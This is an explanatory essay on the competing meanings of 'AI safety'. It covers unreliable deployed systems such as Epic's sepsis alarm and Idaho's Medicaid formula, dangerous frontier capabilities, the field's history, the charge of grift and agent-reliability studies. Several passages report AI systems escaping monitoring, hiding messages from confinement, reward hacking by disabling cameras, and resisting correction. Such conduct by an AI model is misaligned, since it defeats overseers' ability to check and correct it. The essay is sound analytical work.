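# What "AI safety" means: unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, and the charge that the label is a cover

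## What "AI safety" means and where the term came from

AI safety is a research field and a public policy cause that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People use the term for at least two concerns. Some people mean that the AI systems already used in hospitals, offices and cars fail too often to be trusted. Others mean that the most advanced systems can do too much, either by helping someone who wants to cause damage or by acting entirely outside human control. Some critics consider the term itself a grift, a respectable label that brings money or influence to the people who use it.

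Two systems illustrate the difference between the first two meanings. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells hospital record software, released an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared this alarm with its 2022 replacement on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases before onset, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original version went on to develop sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the replacement. More than 100 health care organisations were still running the original in August 2025.

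The other system is Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to a group of companies and software maintainers so that they could repair such flaws, but did not release it to the general public because attackers could also use it to find them.

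Nobody complains that the sepsis alarm is too clever, and nobody's worry about Mythos Preview is that it finds too few bugs.

### The basic terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. A deployed system is a model in use in a particular place, together with the software, procedures and people around it. The difference matters because safety depends on the surroundings as well as the model. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, includes in those surroundings doctors' ability to spot a biased diagnosis and the temptation to rely on software when a hospital is short of staff.

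A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The sepsis alarm does only one task, so it was never a frontier model. Mythos Preview was a frontier model in April 2026, and newer models have followed it.

Capability means the hardest tasks a system can do at least some of the time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe it as a performance ceiling, which they admit is crude. Reliability means how consistently a system does its task correctly across repeated runs, changed conditions and real users. A model that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts has the capability but lacks the reliability. It would be useless to a doctor who gets one answer per patient, but may be good enough for a burglar who can try a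 lock ten times.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Researchers who fear loss of control usually see alignment as the main defence against it. Alignment in this simple sense does not prevent misuse, because a system that pursues its user's aims will do so even when the user is malicious.

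The broadest sense of "AI safety" covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this sense, but many researchers and institutions use a narrower one.

### From "safety engineering" to "accidents"

The fear behind "AI safety" is much older than the term. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces this fear to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed AI up, but he came to fear that a machine far more intelligent than people would be a danger to them, and by 2005 the institute was working on that danger. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

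One of its research associates, Joshua Fox, helped to name the field. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". (The article appeared online in August 2012 and in print in the journal *Topoi* in 2013, so both dates are in use.) They were dissatisfied with machine ethics, which asked which moral theory to build into machines and mostly considered machines no smarter than a person. They argued that the usual ways of controlling an agent would not work on a superhuman machine, because it could escape monitoring and so avoid punishment, and people would have nothing it needed to trade for. Whatever its goal, it would want matter and energy that people also need. Its designers would therefore have to give it goals that favour human beings from the start, and make sure that those goals survived as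 the machine improved itself.

As a stopgap they discussed confinement, which means keeping the machine in sealed hardware and asking it only "safe" questions. In their example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the machine which to test first. A wrong or dishonest answer would waste three years at most, and the reply is so short that the machine could hardly hide a message in it. They reasoned all of this from premises about how a goal-seeking machine would behave, and no such machine existed to test their ideas on.

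The word "engineering" suggested a more modest aim. In MIRI's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy compared the work to product design, where the concern is product liability and the test is whether the system strictly follows its specification. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that this might work for the limited systems of the day but not for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence. Yampolskiy agreed, and concluded that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them. MIRI (2014) kept its focus on general intelligence, arguing that a machine able to pursue goals in almost any setting poses a safety problem that a chess program does not. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took the argument from online forums to the bestseller lists and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety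 movement needs normies*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the subject respectable among machine-learning researchers, and it played down superintelligence. It focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real AI systems. It argued that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It used the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot and sorted the robot's possible accidents by where the design goes wrong.

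- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own cameras (reward hacking).
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, and nobody can stand over it to rule on each item. The problem of supervising it anyway is scalable oversight.
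- The objective may be right and the learning poor. A robot that experiments with mopping should not try a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift, a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use).

The obvious fixes often fail. For instance, to prevent side effects, a designer might penalise any change in the room from its starting state. But this gives the robot a reason to resist changes made by people, or changes that would have happened without it. Amodei and colleagues proposed comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but they noted that doing nothing can also cause harm, as when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

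The list by Amodei and colleagues covers both meanings of "unsafe". The sepsis alarm seems to be a case of distributional shift, since Wong and colleagues name its limited ability to generalise as one likely reason it did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. Better training data would help with that problem. Reward hacking, by contrast, could get worse as systems become more capable, because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to game its reward in a dangerous way, as Amodei and colleagues note.

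The 2016 definition also excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a bank, because it covers only accidents, which are unintended. The paper supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects but treated them as separate subjects. Later writers applied the term more to systems in actual use. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, compiled a timeline of reported failures of existing AI and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to deployed systems to see what the original definitions had missed.

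### How a community formed around the label

By then "AI safety" was also the name of a group of people. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how several overlapping communities merged from the early 2000s onwards. These communities shared an interest in human extinction, artificial general intelligence and two philosophical movements, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and impartial calculation. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of longtermism, defines it as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, ahead of present concerns.

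Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways this community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides that reducing AI risk is the most useful career available, and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. Money sped this process up. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

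The study explains why the same people tend to hold certain ideas, and why those people are found across companies, universities and government. It cannot show whether the ideas are true. It also covers only some of the people who use the label. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out neighbouring groups, including the AI ethics researchers who work on bias, privacy, labour and other present-day harms, and whom commentators often contrast with the safety community. An engineer like Habli, who comes to AI from the older discipline of finding and reducing hazards in machines, fits neither group very well.

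In 2023 heads of government took up the label. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, focused on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around the same time (both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names). The American vice president, Kamala Harris, used the occasion to dispute the summit's emphasis. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs and asked, as Wang reports, "is that not existential for her?"

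International documents have since covered both worries. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* shows that the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, lists fabricated information and misleading medical advice under "malfunctions", the same heading as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes research on building reliable systems and on loss of control.

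### Two views of what makes AI unsafe

The unreliability view is that AI is unsafe mainly because deployed systems fail at tasks people trust them with. In the strongest version of this argument, an institution buys a system because of its test score, lets it make a decision that a trained person used to make, and stops checking it closely. The failures are hard to notice because a wrong answer looks the same as a right one, and they recur wherever the product is used. This argument doesn't depend on guesses about future machines. Excited talk about the powers of AI makes the problem worse by encouraging people to trust these systems.

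The dangerous-capability view is that AI is unsafe mainly because of what advanced systems can do, either for a malicious user or outside human control. The skills used to repair software can also be used to break into it, and developers cannot easily train one ability without the other. An attacker can use a tool that works only some of the time. And if systems that pursue goals become more competent than the people who supervise them, the usual engineering method of waiting for a failure and then correcting it may stop working, because the system could prevent the correction. People who hold this view therefore find little reassurance in a clean safety record so far.

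Both views could be true, even of the same system, but they conflict over whether making a model more competent makes it safer. It usually does if the main problem is unreliability, but if the main problem is capability, the more competent model may be the hazard. Evidence for the first view comes from counting what has gone wrong, and evidence for the second from testing what a system could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which may lock in useless measures if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

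### Five claims inside the charge of grift

The charge that AI safety is a grift contains at least five separate claims, and critics who make it usually mean more than one of them. Wang writes that terms such as "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. Habli complains that an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" takes up attention, but does not accuse anyone of profiting from it.

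- Warnings advertise the product. To call a model dangerous is also to call it powerful, and the page on which Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies and national security also gave the price of access to Mythos Preview. That proves little by itself, since product announcements usually carry a price. Better evidence would be how customers and investors respond to warnings, and whether companies still give them when they lose business by it.
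- Warnings distract from present harms. Testing this means following press coverage, research money and legislation over time, to see whether attention to extinction takes anything away from attention to bias, surveillance or faulty medical software. Attention might not be a fixed quantity.
- Warnings win rules that favour established companies. This is a claim of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern. The evidence lies in the text of bills, in lobbying records, and in what compliance costs a small firm compared with a large one.
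- Warnings provide a living for advocates. Here one has to look at who funds the organisations, what they pay, and what the same people could earn elsewhere. The FTX money is relevant, though an advocate with a salary can still be right.
- The label hides conduct that contradicts it. Critics call this safetywashing: presenting ordinary product work, or weak promises, as progress on safety. The way to check is to set dated commitments beside what the company later did.

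Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. MIRI has called since January 2024 for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. Its staff may well make their living from that message, but a halt would end the sales that the warnings supposedly promote. The claim that warnings are advertising can also conflict with the claim that they are meant to win favourable rules, because a government frightened enough to regulate may take the product off the market. I think the conflict between the advertising and hypocrisy claims is overlooked most often.

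A critic who says companies invented the danger to sell their models cannot consistently blame them for exposing the public to it. The critic can still argue that the companies' careless conduct shows they do not believe their own warnings, but those warnings may be accurate even if they are insincere.

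## How AI systems cause harm by failing to work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a detailed case for the unreliability view. Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI tend to focus on whether a system is fair, whether anyone can explain its decisions and who might abuse it, while nearly everyone takes for granted that the system works. They call this the functionality assumption.

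"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" found that critics of AI, as well as sellers, assume that the systems work. It cites a review of AI ethics guidelines in which few documents mentioned that a product might not work as advertised. Research on fairness often looks for the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment, which assumes that the system is accurate to some degree. Auditors of hiring software mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions.

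The order of the questions matters because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. It also matters in law, because discrimination by an algorithm can raise hard legal questions, while American consumer-protection agencies can already stop companies from making misleading claims about their products. Raji and colleagues think regulators would have plenty of authority under existing law if they treated faulty AI like any other faulty product.

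"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" makes the same point about loss of control, calling it an "extremely premature" concern because an AI system has to work before it can work too well. That judgement has held up less well than the rest of the paper now that there are models like Mythos Preview, which nobody had in 2022. But most of the paper's evidence concerns systems such as benefit calculators and face-matching software, and a better frontier model doesn't help a person whose benefits depend on an old formula.

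### Four classes of failure

To show that the assumption is often false, Raji and colleagues used the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository (AIAAIC), a list of incidents that journalists and others compile. From more than 800 entries they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the product was supposedly AI or data-driven and its failure caused the harm. They tagged these by cause, then merged and revised the tags until they had four classes.

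Some products attempt an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a photo of someone's face, with "no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible connection between a face and a criminal record is bias in whom society treats as a criminal, so the software had nothing real to learn. Other tasks make sense, but the necessary data doesn't exist. Software that predicts where crimes will happen would need an accurate record of past crimes, which better engineering cannot supply. Police records partly reflect where officers looked and which victims reported crimes.

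Engineering failures come from choices made during development, whether a bad design, careless execution or a missing safeguard. In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain were having other people sit their English tests for them. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition software to search its recordings for impostors. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, which left only 3% above suspicion. The Home Office had nobody qualified to check these results, but it started cancelling visas anyway. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, few of them by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues count this as a design failure because far more effort went into finding cheats than into protecting people who were wrongly accused.

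A system may also do well in development and then fail after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks it, or users do something its designers didn't plan for. Google used a language model to help answer search queries. When somebody searched for what to do during a seizure, the search engine returned a list of things *not* to do, because the model had missed the negation.

Communication failures leave the buyer with a false idea of what the product can do. Amazon sold a face-matching service called Rekognition to police departments. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used it to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that police should accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 95% or 99%. However, the ACLU had used the default setting, Amazon's promotional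 material used 80% or 85%, and the advice to set a higher threshold was in manuals that users did not read. At least one police customer said it had never heard of that advice.

The classes overlap. Raji and colleagues put Epic's sepsis alarm under engineering failures because the testing before release seems to have been inadequate, but the alarm also failed to adapt to new hospitals, which would make it a failure after deployment. A more serious limit is that they chose the 283 cases because something had gone wrong. The cases show how many ways AI can fail, but they can't support the paper's opening claim that deployed systems "often do not work", because that would also require a count of the systems that do.

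### From a wrong output to an injured person

A wrong output causes harm only when somebody acts on it. Usually a person or an office trusts the output too much, nobody later in the process catches the mistake, and someone else is harmed. This is true whether the output is a fraud score or a military target, though there may be far less time to check a target.

In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to set limits on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The developers had to throw out two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and they built the formula on the rest. Some people's support then dropped suddenly. When the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state had arrived at the new amounts, officials said the method was a trade secret. People could appeal, but the staff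 who heard the appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the result. The flaws came out only after a class action led a court to order the state to disclose the formula.

The appeals staff had no way to test the number they were given, so a wrong one could get past them even if they were not gullible. Corrections can also come too late. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

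People can also trust a system too little. If most alarms are false, staff learn to ignore them, including the true ones.

### The sepsis alarm in numbers

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent test of Epic's original sepsis alarm. The software recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. The team counted any score of 6 or more as an alert and applied this rule to 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

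| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of all stays.

Even the correct alerts were often useless, because doctors were already treating the patient. The alarm flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

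Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* compares the results with Epic's own figures. The usual measure is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. Epic replied that the hospital had not tuned the software and had picked a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 cases that the low one missed.

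The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The alarm's apparent accuracy depends heavily on timing. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, in 63% when it had only the data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its alerts were based to some extent on what doctors had already worked out.

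The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. At another health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts.

All of this concerns an old product. Its 2022 replacement is more accurate and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trains on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but that staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The replacement also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan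 fell into that gap.

Neither test measured how many patients the alarm harmed or saved. The tests show that hundreds of hospitals installed a poor predictor before anyone independent had checked it. That is bad practice, but a poor predictor used alongside competent doctors may do little harm beyond wasting their time.

### What counts of failures can measure

Language models make a different kind of error, usually called hallucination, in which they produce false statements that read just like true ones. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a Manhattan judge punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the later cases involve people without a lawyer, who often use these tools because they can't get one.

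Professionals still make the same mistake. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled on *Payne v. State*, a criminal case involving two citations to invented precedents and two that misrepresented real decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of such cases, lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as users of AI, though nobody has identified the tool. A judge is supposed to check a prosecutor's citations. The Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

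Charlotin's database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, but the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

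The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Only 712 were in the database when 2025 ended, so more than 200 older cases seem to have been found later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. If judges grew tired of writing about fake citations, the count would fall even if lawyers and litigants kept filing them.

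General incident databases such as AIAAIC have the same weakness on a larger scale. They cannot give a failure rate, because they don't record the occasions when a system worked. A rising total could mean that AI is getting worse, that more people are using it, or that more reporters are looking for failures. They also over-represent failures whose victims can complain. A tenant who loses a flat because of a faulty screening report, for example, may never learn that software was involved. The databases can still show that a kind of failure exists and help trace how it happened, which is how Raji and colleagues used theirs.

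Errors can be counted more reliably where every output can be checked. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for works that do not exist. The number of these fake references rose sharply after researchers began using language models, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. This method doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it counts only one type of error. The harm from each error is also hard to judge, since some fake references are never looked up and so mislead nobody.

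### Whether an imperfect system can be safer than the alternative

The main objection to the unreliability view is that people make mistakes too. A hospital without a sepsis alarm relies on tired doctors and nurses to notice sepsis, and a passenger without a robotaxi gets a human driver. If a system fails less often than what it replaces, refusing to use it because it fails may lead to more deaths.

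Sepsis alarms offer some evidence for this. Alerts from a different alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, are right about 27% of the time, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, which is hardly better than the second Epic model at its best hospital. Yet *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals in which mortality was 18.7% (3.3 percentage points) lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. TREWS's designers had worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, which may be why staff paid attention to it.

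However, the study did not assign patients at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates it at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill, and both factors affect who survives. So the TREWS result doesn't prove that the alarm saves lives, but it suggests that a high rate of false alarms is not enough reason to reject an alarm.

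Driverless cars provide much better data. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries. An 82% reduction of that size implies that Waymo had roughly 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

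Waymo has an interest in that comparison, but an independent one also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, looked at about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical of the comparison because crash data are much harder to sort for driverless cars than for human drivers. Still, sorting errors would have to be very large to account for all of a threefold difference.

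In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused freeway rides across the country, though it said nobody had been hurt and kept its cars running on city streets.

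The crash figures are compatible with the ban because closed freeway lanes, which the software handles badly, are too rare to have much effect on an average over millions of ordinary miles. When a human driver misreads a road closure, only that driver makes the mistake, but every Waymo car running the same software may make it. That is a reason to keep the cars off freeways until Waymo fixes the problem, but not to send their city passengers back to human drivers, who on this evidence would injure more people.

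The objection is strong for Waymo because people have measured how both its cars and human drivers perform. Raji and colleagues describe no comparable measurement for Idaho's formula or the British voice tests, and without one, "better than a human" is an unsupported sales claim.

A comparison in medicine also appears to favour AI. Microsoft tested a diagnostic system and physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests, and the system reached the right diagnosis far more often.

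That makes it hard to argue that AI is simply bad at diagnosis. But a simulated case leaves out much of what went wrong with the sepsis alarm. Someone has already examined the simulated patient and written down the findings, and may have known the diagnosis when choosing what to include. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a real ward has missing test results and nurses with many other alerts to answer. A simulation also doesn't show what happens when the system is wrong and the doctor has come to trust it.

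## Whether more capable models are also more reliable

If new models stop making the mistakes that older ones made, the unreliability view describes a temporary problem. Frontier models have plainly become more capable, but that doesn't show that they fail less often or in ways people can anticipate. The score that developers usually publish can rise while reliability stays the same.

### What an average score leaves out

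Models are usually scored on average accuracy, the share of tasks they get right. Two agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database, could both score 60% but differ in reliability. A steady agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while an erratic one has a 60% chance of success on every task. A company can find out what the steady agent does well and give it only that work, but it can't safely leave the erratic agent unsupervised on any task.

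Repeating each task shows the difference between the two. In five attempts at each task, the erratic agent would solve about 99% of the tasks at least once but only 8% every time, while the steady agent would solve 60% by either count. Researchers call the share solved at least once in k attempts pass@k, which is close to capability. They call the share solved on all k attempts pass^k, which is closer to reliability.

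Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve measures of this kind. For outcome consistency, they run a task several times, take the share of successes p, and compute (2p − 1)². A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five attempts and refuses the identical request on the other two, which gives a consistency of 0.04.

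Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that lets an agent block changes to its code whenever the agent is more than 85% confident of having found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it will hold up dozens of harmless changes. Even an agent that is well calibrated on average can report confidence that doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, for instance if it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence about everything. They therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right.

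Robustness to rewording is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" scores poorly on this measure, though it would get full marks on a test that used only the first wording.

### How errors add up over a long task

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ.

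| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most 100-step tasks. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks ten times as long at the same rate of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a short test, but it can make a useless agent useful.

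The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but real agents can fix some of their mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and fix the bug. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Mistakes can also depend on each other in harmful ways. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result.

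The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports estimates from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff without anyone stepping in. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures allow a rough test of whether mistakes accumulate at a constant rate. If they did, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%, well below the reported 35%. The agents may be correcting some of their own mistakes, but OpenAI's researchers may also be choosier about which long tasks they delegate.

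### Two years of reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested each agent with five paraphrases of the instructions and with deliberate faults in its tools.

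Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, even among the newest models. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse. The newest models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

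Consistency can stay flat, or even fall, while agents fail less often. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so a model that never solves a task is perfectly consistent. If an agent improves from solving a task 10% of the time to solving it 50% of the time, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although it fails far less often. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. A user in 2026 could well see many fewer failures than a user in 2024, but the study shows that on open-ended tasks the remaining failures are about as hard to predict as before.

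Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would necessarily be consistent, but reply that no current model is near that level on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. The reply is sound for a company choosing between two models today. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a model could become reliable at the particular job a company needs done even as researchers write harder tests.

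The study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Faulty tests can also make a model look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues found better accuracy and calibration on a corrected subset of τ-bench than on the full benchmark, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so wrong answer keys do not explain the consistency results.

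### Random mistakes and built-in ones

A user's options for dealing with a mistake depend on whether the model would make it again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, the tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among different answers. Total error is bias squared plus variance. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0, when every mistake is systematic, to 1, when every mistake is random.

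Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their mistakes became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Mistakes were still more random in the longer attempts, though accuracy was similar. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier.

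Incoherence is the random share of a model's errors, so it can rise even as random errors become rarer. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 and the random part falls from 10 to 5, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though random error has halved. The study therefore gives no reason to think that larger models are less reliable overall, but it does suggest that scale alone will not make failures on hard tasks systematic.

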